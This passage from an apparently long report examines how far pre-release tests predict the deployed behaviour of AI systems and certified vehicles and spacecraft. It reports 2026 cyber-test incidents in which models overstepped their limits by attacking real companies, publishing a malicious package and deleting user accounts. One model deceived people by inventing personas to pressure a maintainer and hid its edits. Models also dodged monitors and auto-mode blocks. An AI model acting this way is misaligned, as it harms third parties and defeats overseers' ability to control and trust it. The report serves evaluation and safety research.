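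The simulation was more useful when a rate changed a lot. It beat the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. However, a developer does not know before release which rates will change.

The simulation was also fairly good at predicting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. For forbidden content, the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the usual test in 7. For changes of any size, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

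Less evidence supports the audit for new misbehaviour. Its one success involved calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers found in hindsight that the audit would have revealed it before release.

### Why the worst forecast failed

The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. It predicted a sharp fall, but the rate more than tripled.

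The error could have come from using GPT-5.2's conversations or from differences between the test environment and the real product. To separate these explanations, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the test environment. A perfect environment would have reproduced the real misbehaviour rates, but this one did not, and its differences from the product were the main source of the largest errors. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5.

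Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that the test generated replies with different software from that used for real traffic. They say they have since fixed this. If they are right, the test missed most cases of calculator hacking because of this software difference, even though it used the correct model and real users' messages.

An accurate forecast does not prove that the test environment is accurate, because the two kinds of error sometimes cancelled out. Developers can run a better check before a release by having the current model continue its own recorded conversations in the test environment. If its misbehaviour rates there differ from those in real use by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the environment.

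### Tool use and evaluation awareness

Tools make the simulation harder. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and the results depend on files and servers that have changed since the recording. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be too dangerous.

In a separate experiment with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used its coding tool Codex, a language model supplied the tool results. The researchers gave it four aids:

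- the tool results from the original session
- a copy of the code from that time, on which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

A judge model then compared real and simulated continuations of the same session. The simulator's realism win rate was 11.6% with none of these aids and 49.5% with all four, almost the ideal 50%.

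This is a much better result than Ahlqvist and colleagues got with their recreated Claude Code sessions, which the larger models recognised as tests in more than 70% of pairs. The two results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's judge compared only the last turn and the sessions came from a subset for which the company had the complete code. Still, a real project and a real history probably make a test harder to recognise than a real scaffold with invented files does.

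Recorded chats also look much less like tests. GPT-5.2, when asked to classify transcripts, labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. The conventional tests were often recognisable by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones, so at most about 14%. But the simulated conversations were mostly ordinary, so the result does not show that the method could make a sabotage scenario believable.

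### Old conversations, rare harms and new uses

The chat version of deployment simulation is an open-loop test, since it scores one reply and the user never responds to it. The earlier replies came from the old model, and the user's messages were reactions to them. As with recorded drives, small differences can add up over many turns. If the new model is more flattering, for example, a lonely user might after ten messages be confiding in it in a way that no recorded conversation contains.

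So far, there is little sign that this matters much. Simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve forecasts in preliminary experiments. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with much older models, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat result is good news for outside testers, who have no access to a company's private records. But all the models tested belonged to one series, and errors could be larger for a successor that differs more from its predecessor.

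Rare harms are a more serious problem. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has a 9.5% chance of containing it. A 95% chance would require about 30 million.

The audit needs more than one example to recognise a new kind of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would find anything that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, they calculated that it could reliably find only behaviours that occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies. The audit could miss a slightly rarer behaviour that would still occur almost 3,000 times in 100 million replies. To make rare failures easier to find, they suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this in the calculation.

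Sampling more recorded conversations does not help predict how a new model will behave in uses that did not exist when the conversations took place. If the new model can make payments and the old one could not, the old conversations contain no payments and so cannot reveal payment errors.

### Nubank's tests stop at the tools

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tests its customer service agents on simulated customers. The test is closed-loop because each customer message responds to what the agent has just written. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank uses this test to decide which changes to try on real customers. Engineers run the current and changed agents in the same simulator, and a language model grades the conversations. If the changed agent meets a criterion set in advance, it qualifies for a live trial against the current one.

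The simulated customers are not very realistic. They write a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, and the bank's experts correctly classified 77 of 100 transcripts as real or simulated. But the bank mainly needs to know which version is better. Among four versions of one agent, the simulator ranked the best and the worst correctly but swapped the middle two.

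The bank also tested 29 configurations of open models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose one to replace GPT-5.2. In a live trial, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. This is good evidence that the simulator helps find a more useful agent, but the trial did not measure rare harmful errors, such as sending a card to the wrong address.

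When the agent calls a tool that could change something, such as one that orders a replacement card, the simulator intercepts the call and a language model invents the result. The simulator has no database behind these results, but it keeps them consistent with a partial record of the customer's situation and rules about how the tools relate to one another. Tools that only look up information may stay connected.

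This was enough to catch a serving configuration that lacked a *tool-call parser*, the software that turns the model's written request for a tool into a command. Without a parser, even a correctly written request has no effect. A test of the model's answers alone could easily miss this.

The test covered the agent up to the point where it called a tool. Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that it did not cover the back-end systems' behaviour, latency, persistent state or side effects. Suppose the agent orders a replacement card and the bank's system creates the order, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent tries again, and the customer receives two cards. The simulator would probably have returned a confirmation the first time, just as the mock file server never timed out.

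The researchers say that other methods are better for testing the tools themselves. This is reasonable, and the Ariane board accepted stand-ins on a similar condition. But the duplicate card results from the interaction between the agent and the back end. The agent correctly retries a failed order, and the back end correctly processes each order it receives, so both could pass if tested separately.

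### The same model on different serving software

Nubank's missing parser is an extreme example of a fault that also affects other models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the vLLM serving engine. The model had made 1,286 tool calls without a formatting error on Moonshot's own service, but only 218 worked at first on vLLM. This was mainly because vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of answering it. A strict parser also discarded some usable calls. Repairs raised the number of successful calls to about 1,000.

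One remaining fault is more relevant to safety. On vLLM, the model sometimes called tools that the current request had not offered. Moonshot's own service prevents this with a component that restricts what the model can write. This safeguard is part of the serving stack, so the results of a safety test on Moonshot's service would not apply to another company's service that lacks it. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) points out that a provider may also reject a request before the model runs. A tester could then mistake a filter's refusal for the model's.

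Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between the company's own service and other providers' services. Moonshot now publishes tests that providers can use to check their installations, including tests with long answers, which reveal memory faults that short tests miss.

Results can differ between serving engines even when the software has no obvious fault. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on five serving engines and a reference program, with the same weights, prompts and type of graphics processor. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, scored between 61.9% and 78.5% on the same maths problems. Its vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, varied by 8.9 percentage points. Other models were much more stable, and Qwen3 30B's maths scores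 differed by only 0.09 points.

*Batching*, in which a server processes several requests together, may also affect a model's behaviour. It can change how the processor rounds numbers, which can occasionally change an answer from refusal to compliance or the reverse. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, first found changes in 0.51% of safety verdicts. A manual review of 63 candidates found that only 17 were real changes, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Across 15 models, changes towards refusal were about twice as common as changes towards compliance.

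Batching is therefore a minor problem for most tests. It matters more for a claim that a model complies with fewer than one harmful request in a thousand, because 0.16% is above that rate. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the deployed system's batch settings.

### Faults that developers found after release

Companies also miss faults in their own products. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints that Codex had become worse. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found several small causes rather than a single large one. The model performed slightly worse on some older hardware, which OpenAI then removed. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in the software that constrains the model's output made the model switch languages mid-answer.

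Some faults depend on how busy the servers are. According to the news report *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, users of Zhipu AI's GLM-5 models received garbled and repetitive output during complex coding tasks. The faults appeared only under realistic load, in three to five of every 10,000 requests. A tester who sends one request at a time to an idle server would not see them.

The scaffold can also hide faults. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in March and April 2026 to three changes in the product, while the serving stack was unaffected. One change was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning at every later turn too, and the model became forgetful and repetitive.

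The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. A test that runs a task without a long break never triggers it. Two unrelated changes, one of them an experiment that ran only inside the company, also made the bug harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

Another change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of testing showed no problem, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one test. Anthropic measured the quality of the model's work, not its safety, but a model that loses its earlier reasoning could also lose its reason for leaving a file alone.

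In response, OpenAI moved all internal use of Codex to the same setup its customers use, and Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. These changes make employees more likely to run into the same faults as customers, but only if they use the product in similar ways.

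## The cyber test incidents of summer 2026

When testers measure a model's hacking skills, they deliberately use a different configuration from the one customers use. They switch off the *cyber classifiers*, programs that block requests and actions that could serve a cyberattack, because they would learn little about how well the model can attack if it were blocked. In 2026, several models tested this way attacked real companies or tried to deceive real people.

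The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a secret piece of data, the flag.

### Anthropic's tests: an internet connection by mistake

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in exercises from the same outside supplier. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. No prompt listed the systems the model could attack.

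- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all of them scanners run by security companies. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.
- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag on its practice target, so it attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded users' data and deleted a user account. Four runs attacked this company.
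- An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down after 24 hours, as its settings required. The model went looking for it and broke into an unrelated system. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable in January. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's evaluation harness made the command fail. It tried seven more times during the run, and also gained administrator access to an outsider's machine.

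In the last two cases, the harness helped create the behaviour. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working command for ending an impossible task, the model always used it within four turns of finding its target gone. In replays from a later point in the run, when the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

In July, the company called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that the internet was part of the exercise. It withdrew that judgement in September, and now thinks the models were reckless and biased towards the conclusion that let them continue.

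### The institute's test: an internet connection on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts at two practice networks, and in 10 of these attempts the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same attempt.

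In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

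The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended limits. The error cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped those limits in runs with correct instructions.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35%. But they weren't all independent, because one agent left public messages that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Testers can't reset the internet between runs as they can a practice network.

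### What a test without safeguards can establish

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), an account of a later test, gives the institute's reason for removing safeguards. Classifiers are meant to block unsanctioned activity, so switching them off lets testers see what the model attempts. This is the right configuration for a claim about the model's tendencies. If a classifier had ended every run at the first suspicious command, nobody would have learned that Mythos 5 was willing to invent people.

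The product's risk also depends on how often real tasks resemble the test and how many attacks the safeguards stop. Suppose a model attacks outsiders in one of five hacking exercises that it cannot solve, one in 10,000 real tasks resembles such an exercise, and the safeguards stop nine of ten attacks. The product would then attack an outsider about once in 500,000 tasks. The test measured only the first of these three rates. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions behind the incidents arise in deployment.

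Anthropic found its incidents by searching a large archive for bad behaviour, so the incidents prove that the behaviour is possible but don't show how often it happens. The institute can also count the harmless runs, so it has a rough rate for one pair of practice networks with classifiers off.

Safeguards also appear to differ between Anthropic's products. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, mainly for defensive security work, and without the classifiers built into Claude Fable 5, a related model that is generally available. The institute says that the configurations it tested are not commercially available. Still, they are closer to what an invited security team uses than to what a Fable 5 customer uses.

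### Would the usual safeguards have stopped the attacks?

Anthropic ran the records of the first three incidents through safeguards that had been off or absent during the tests. The cyber classifiers for Fable 5 and two later models triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of every record. This is weak evidence that the classifiers can detect a runaway agent, because the opening instructions described an attack exercise and the classifiers would have blocked a legitimate exercise too.

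The company therefore also gave the classifiers only the models' actions. The classifiers flagged more than 40% of turns in each incident, many of them before the model had reached the internet, and one flag is enough to end a session. They would therefore have protected outsiders without determining whether the target was real. This works only in a product whose users don't need to carry out such attacks.

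Claude Code's *auto mode* is more selective. It checks each action the agent proposes, blocks those that look dangerous and lets the agent continue. Anthropic also tested an *offline monitor*, which reviews records afterward.

| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | What the model did after a block | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried a similar action again | Flagged about 1% of actions |
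| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the company | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Research model | 7% | Rarely resumed the attack | Flagged the incident, mainly because the model itself had remarked on the harm |

Auto mode would mostly have failed to block the research model. Anthropic suggests the run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode has instructions to permit. One early block might have stopped the attack, since this model rarely resumed an attack after being blocked. But with a block rate of 7%, nobody could rely on a block coming before the harm.

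The percentages come from an open-loop test. Nothing blocked Mythos 5 in the recorded run, so each later action followed from an earlier one that auto mode might have prevented. The evidence of how the model behaves after a block comes from a small number of closed-loop replays, in which it made only simple changes to get round the blocks. Anthropic believes that auto mode would have stopped it, but did not test enough to say how often the model would have succeeded.

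The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably catch all of these behaviours, but the company built them after the incidents, so this result is weak evidence of how they will handle a different kind of failure.

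### Signs of reality and signs of permission

If the models attacked because they thought the targets were fake, better evidence that the targets were real should have stopped them. Anthropic tested this on Opus 4.7 by replaying its run from a point before the attack, with one piece of information added.

| Added information | Kind of cue | Replays with any action against the company | Replays with changes, scans or attempts to bypass a login |
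|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing an established business | Realism | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | Authorisation | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | Authorisation | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made almost no difference because Opus 4.7 already thought the company was real. When researchers interrupted the run to ask, it said so 89% of the time. 75% of the time, it said it had permission to enter the system, apparently assuming that the organisers had arranged this with the company. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

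Much of the work on realistic tests is meant to convince a model that its surroundings are real. That would have made little difference for Opus 4.7. A tester who copied the company's website perfectly but left out the access notice would have measured 69% instead of 23%. Not all real systems have such notices, so a test has to match the deployed system on this point.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When it was about to commit to publishing the package, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays without signs of a real network and 88% with them. It kept acting outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet ended its attempts to publish by the original route, but in 22% of replays it then searched for a simulated way to publish.

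A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked, but not for long. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. A rule given once at the start may therefore be poor protection in a run of almost 1,900 actions. A test that repeats the rule just before the model has a chance to break it would make the model look safer than it is.

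### When the model is right that nothing is real

Replays start from a record in which a model has already gone wrong, so they can't show how often models go wrong on their own. To measure that, Anthropic built new exercises on a simulated internet, with an AI auditor generating the environment. The exercises could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system.

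In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took such an action 82% of the time, Opus 5 31% and Mythos 5.1 33%. The last two are newer than Mythos 5 and clearly did better, but neither did better than Opus 4.7, which did so in 22% of runs in this test although it had attacked a real company. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order of the models or the absolute rates, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour.

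In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 described the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted the infrastructure as real but described the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after describing the environment as a simulation.

They were right that they were in a simulation, which makes the result hard to interpret. Two models could each act harmfully in 31% of these runs for different reasons. One might be good at spotting simulations and break the rules only when it has found convincing signs of one. The other might decide that it must be in a simulation whenever it gets stuck. On the real internet, only the second would attack outsiders. The replication cannot distinguish between them because all of its runs were simulated.

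The original incidents do contain such runs, and they count against Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own, without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody had asked the model for a verdict during the incident and it often gave none. But it described 72% of the results as part of the simulation, so the missing verdicts explain only part of the gap.

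Anthropic considers attacks on simulated people worrying, even if they harm nobody, because models may be unable to tell reliably whether their surroundings are real. Many of their training environments are simulations, so they may assume they are in another one when in doubt. This mistake also happens in real use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often models showed awareness of a simulation in the company's own internal traffic. The paper recommends that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model says that its surroundings are simulated. That is reasonable for finding failures, but the 31% figure still can't be taken as the rate on the real internet.

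### The October analyses of the institute's incident

The paper by Järviniemi and colleagues reports the institute's own investigation of the attack on the software project. They used the scaffold's summarization feature. When a long run fills the model's context, the scaffold replaces the history with a summary, and the model continues from there. The original summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", so it passed the mistaken idea on to the next stretch of work.

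The researchers made this wording neutral, then added up to 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four details added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 replays. Adding a section headed "do not attack" reduced this to three of 25.

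Five of the six other models in this comparison also often continued when they answered that continuing would cause real harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young had warned about this gap between what a model answers and what an agent does. The size of the gap depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent for the others.

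They also ran a fully simulated test with 100 hacking scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise. This test and Anthropic's replication had four models in common.

| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (the institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
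| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did worst by a wide margin in both tests, but the results for the newer models differ greatly between them. Some of the difference comes from the scoring, because a faked identity alone counted in Anthropic's test. The scenarios and the auditors' instructions differed too. Opus 4.8's figure in the institute's test may also be too low, because the model ran out of context in 153 of 200 runs.

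The models' suspicions could have distorted both sets of results. A model may behave worse than it would on a real network if it believes its targets are simulated, and better if it suspects that its alignment is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the suspicion of an alignment test in only 2% of the institute's runs, but the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. The 33% for Mythos 5.1 may therefore be higher than the rate in real use, and the 0.3% may be lower.

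For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues are not confident that better alignment explains the newer models' improvement. Anthropic had suggested in September that changes in training were responsible. It compared the final Mythos 5 with a version that received more training in accepting legitimate limits. The extra training lowered the average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased. This is better evidence than a comparison of different models, because both versions came from the same checkpoint. But the scores come from simulated scenarios, and the extra training could also have made the model quicker to recognise a test.

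On the same day in October, Anthropic published its own analysis of the institute's incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and agreed that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarises the finding as severe overreach and dishonesty. Anthropic had found no attempts to conceal anything and no coordination between agents in its own four incidents. The institute's runs contained both, so the company's earlier, milder description of the model did not hold in a different test.

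### Why earlier audits missed the behaviour

Anthropic audits its models before release with the same kind of automated auditor that later got Mythos 5 to act harmfully in 82% of runs. The auditor could elicit this behaviour, but nobody had given it a scenario that would do so. Anthropic says it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits.

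The incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and that length may also have mattered. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to publish its package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that it might affect real systems. When it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, that share was close to zero. A short audit would have captured only the earlier, more candid answers. Anthropic is now adding tests that run for thousands of turns, along with impossible tasks and tests of several agents together.

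Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with some early exercises in respecting limits. The version without these exercises scored slightly worse on the alignment tests. This was a faint warning, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now says leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

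Good results in tests for another kind of misbehaviour did not prevent the incidents. Opus 4.7 had the best record in the institute's sabotage tests, but those tests measured whether a model would work against its task. In the cyber incidents, the models did harm by pursuing their task too persistently.

AISI had allowed open internet access when testing earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider this soon enough. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

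In September, it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation, so that no action could reach an outsider. The model tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. But in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, and Järviniemi and colleagues caution that the model might behave differently in an exercise with real internet access.

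## What certification rules demand of a test environment

AISI decided for itself how closely its simulated test of GPT-6 Astra should resemble a real network. Makers of aircraft, spacecraft and automated vehicles must follow rules about when a test may differ from the deployed system. Most of these rules allow a substitute system if the developer justifies it.

### Aircraft software and the target computer

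Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe judge airliner software by a document called DO-178C. It lets developers run many tests on an ordinary computer or an emulator. But they have to run selected tests on the *target computer*, the hardware that will run the software in the aircraft, because some errors occur only there. Developers must show that the software is compatible with the target computer as a separate objective from showing that it fulfils its requirements.

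DO-178C also lists errors that such tests typically reveal. The list, as reproduced by Parasoft, a seller of testing tools, includes mishandled interrupts, missed time limits, competition for a data connection, wrong responses to hardware failures and errors in the interfaces between hardware and software. The space station computers that crashed under full load had missed their time limits. NASA's software handbook warns that interrupt and memory problems often appear only in tests on the real platform.

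Suppose a program stores a height as a 32-bit number, but the aircraft's processor handles only 16 bits at a time, so it writes the number in two halves. If an interrupt arrives between the two writes as the height rises from 65,535 to 65,536, another part of the program may read half of the old number and half of the new one, and get either 0 or 131,071. A desktop computer writes all 32 bits at once, so this error never appears in tests there. A wrong formula for the height, however, would give the same wrong answer on both machines.

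Developers have argued about how far analysis can replace testing on the target computer. The British company QinetiQ objected that two paragraphs in a draft memorandum by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, contradicted each other. The first ruled out simulation as a way to show compatibility with the target computer. The next let applicants analyse the differences between simulation and target and explain "why these differences are acceptable". The paragraphs are consistent if the analysis supports only tests of what the software computes, while compatibility must always be tested on the real hardware.

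### Road vehicle software

Part 6 of ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers software. According to Verifysoft's *ISO 26262 Road Vehicles*, the test environment for software units must correspond "as closely as possible" to the target environment. Developers may test in a different environment, but they must analyse the differences and use this analysis to specify additional tests on the target. Synopsys' *Meeting ISO 26262 Software Standards* shows that the 2018 edition has a separate table of test environments for the finished embedded software.

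A program might count milliseconds in a 64-bit integer on the developer's computer but in a 32-bit integer in the car. A signed 32-bit counter overflows after 24.9 days, which is longer than any ordinary test lasts. A developer who has listed this difference knows to test for it, and can start the counter just below its limit on the car's own computer to see within seconds whether the overflow does any harm.

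ISO states that ISO 26262 does not address "nominal performance", meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken. This matters for automated driving because a developer could follow the standard carefully and still miss a problem like the one in the small car's modular driver, which overlooked obstacles although every part worked as designed. The EU's rules for automated vehicles, discussed below, cover both faults and missed detections.

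### "Test as you fly" and its exceptions

Under NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025), projects should test "in as flight-like a configuration as possible" at every level, from single components to the whole spacecraft. According to the rules, every project will have exceptions because nobody can fully reproduce space on Earth. Engineers identify each exception, assess its risk and look for ways to reduce it. They then discuss every exception, even if earlier ones were accepted, in a review with representatives of each engineering division.

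Several related rules address problems seen on Ariane 5 and Starliner:

- Engineers should requalify hardware from earlier missions if its environment or use changes.
- Flight software developers should have a test computer with processors, memory and interfaces like those on the spacecraft.
- The complete software should run without interruption for 36 to 72 hours, depending on the mission's class, because frequent restarts can hide faults that build up slowly.

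The rules exempt standard components with "established reliability", although projects should still track the remaining risk. This exemption is harder to defend, because Ariane 5's inertial unit, which had worked on Ariane 4, might have qualified for it.

The 2025 revision also weakened the formal status of the rules. Under the previous version, as GlobalSpec (2023) describes it, a project needed a waiver for an exception, and the waiver covered only the elements it named. Goddard has now largely abolished waivers and calls the rules guidelines. The change may encourage engineers to report exceptions earlier, since they no longer have to negotiate each one. But a project manager who disagrees with the reviewers now has more freedom to go ahead.

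NASA has no agency-wide "test like you fly" standard. Gill and colleagues write that each programme therefore sets its own requirements, and often accepts the risks from differences between test and flight at the end, when little time or money remains to reduce them. They propose a common process for the Artemis moon missions. Engineers would compare every planned test with the flight, score how closely the equipment matches, and record each difference as an exception. They would then assess what problems the test could miss as a result, pass the remaining risk to the programme's managers, and enter everything in a shared database so that managers could see all the exceptions together before a launch.

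### The EU's credibility assessment for driving simulators

European authorities must approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles that operate in a defined area, on a fixed route or as self-parking cars. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence if they show that the simulation is credible. The original 2022 text, which the Commission has since amended, describes the assessment in detail:

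1. The manufacturer describes the simulation tools, the purpose of the tests, and the assumptions and known limits of each model. It must justify why the remaining difference between simulated and real results is acceptable for that purpose.
2. It considers how badly people could be hurt if a tool is wrong, and how much the tool's results influence the driving system. Depending on the answer, the tool may need a full assessment or none.
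3. It checks the simulation's code, estimates numerical errors such as rounding, and searches for combinations of inputs that make the simulation behave unrealistically.
4. It varies the model's parameters to find out which of them affect the results most, and calibrates those with particular care.
5. It compares simulated and real results in chosen scenarios, using measures such as the detection rate, the car's speed or the moment when it brakes. The match must meet a threshold defined earlier in the analysis.
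6. It estimates the uncertainty in the inputs, parameters and structure of the models and calculates how much uncertainty this causes in the results. If necessary, it adds a safety margin.
7. It records all of this in a "simulation handbook", together with the software versions, the data and the training of the staff.

The outcome is a range of conditions in which the simulation may count as evidence, instead of a general certificate of realism. Suppose a simulated car passes a cyclist at 1.2 metres, with an uncertainty of 0.3 metres. If the car must keep at least one metre away, the manufacturer cannot rely on this result, because the real distance could be 0.9 metres. The manufacturer can instead test the case on a track or make the car keep farther away.

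The regulation does not specify how closely simulated and real results must match. A single threshold would make little sense for every sensor, tyre and junction, but without one, the manufacturer has to propose the standard for judging its own simulator. The manufacturer can also choose whether to validate the models of single subsystems, the vehicle model with its environment, the sensor models with their environment, or the complete system, and "one or more" of these can be enough. On the small car, validating only the vehicle model would have missed the unrealistic depth data that hid the crashes.

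The approval authority must assess the manufacturer's documents and may run its own physical tests. The regulation also lists tests with dummy vehicles and pedestrians. In one, the car ahead swerves and reveals a stationary obstacle. Such tests check the car directly, but they cover far fewer situations than the simulation.

### The draft UN regulation

The United Nations has prepared similar rules for a larger group of countries. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the work took roughly ten years. The work produced one regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals, and a separate technical regulation that countries with different systems, such as the United States, can adopt into their own law.

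The UN's vehicle forum voted for the rules in June 2026, and news reports described them as adopted, but the approval regulation was still legally a draft in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of Draft Regulation 185 on 30 July. It will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than one fifth of those countries object within six months, by late January 2027. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* also gives January 2027 as the target.

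Test environments, including virtual ones, must meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News (2026). But the drafters put less weight on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces this explanation from the forum's session report.

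*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, a company that sells testing software, quotes a paragraph under which assessors judge the "combined coverage" of simulation, track tests and road tests. Combining them is sensible because a track test can fill a gap that a simulator leaves. But a list of covered conditions can hide gaps in the evidence. For example, if a manufacturer tests braking on a dry track and then simulates wet roads with a tyre model calibrated on that track, the list includes both conditions even though nobody has measured how the car brakes in the wet.

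GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June 2026 proposal for the technical regulation to require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN's experts were still revising the guidance for assessors in September. The UN already has a separate regulation for driver assistance systems, with its own annex on the credibility of simulations, but a human driver remains responsible in those cars.

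### General-purpose AI

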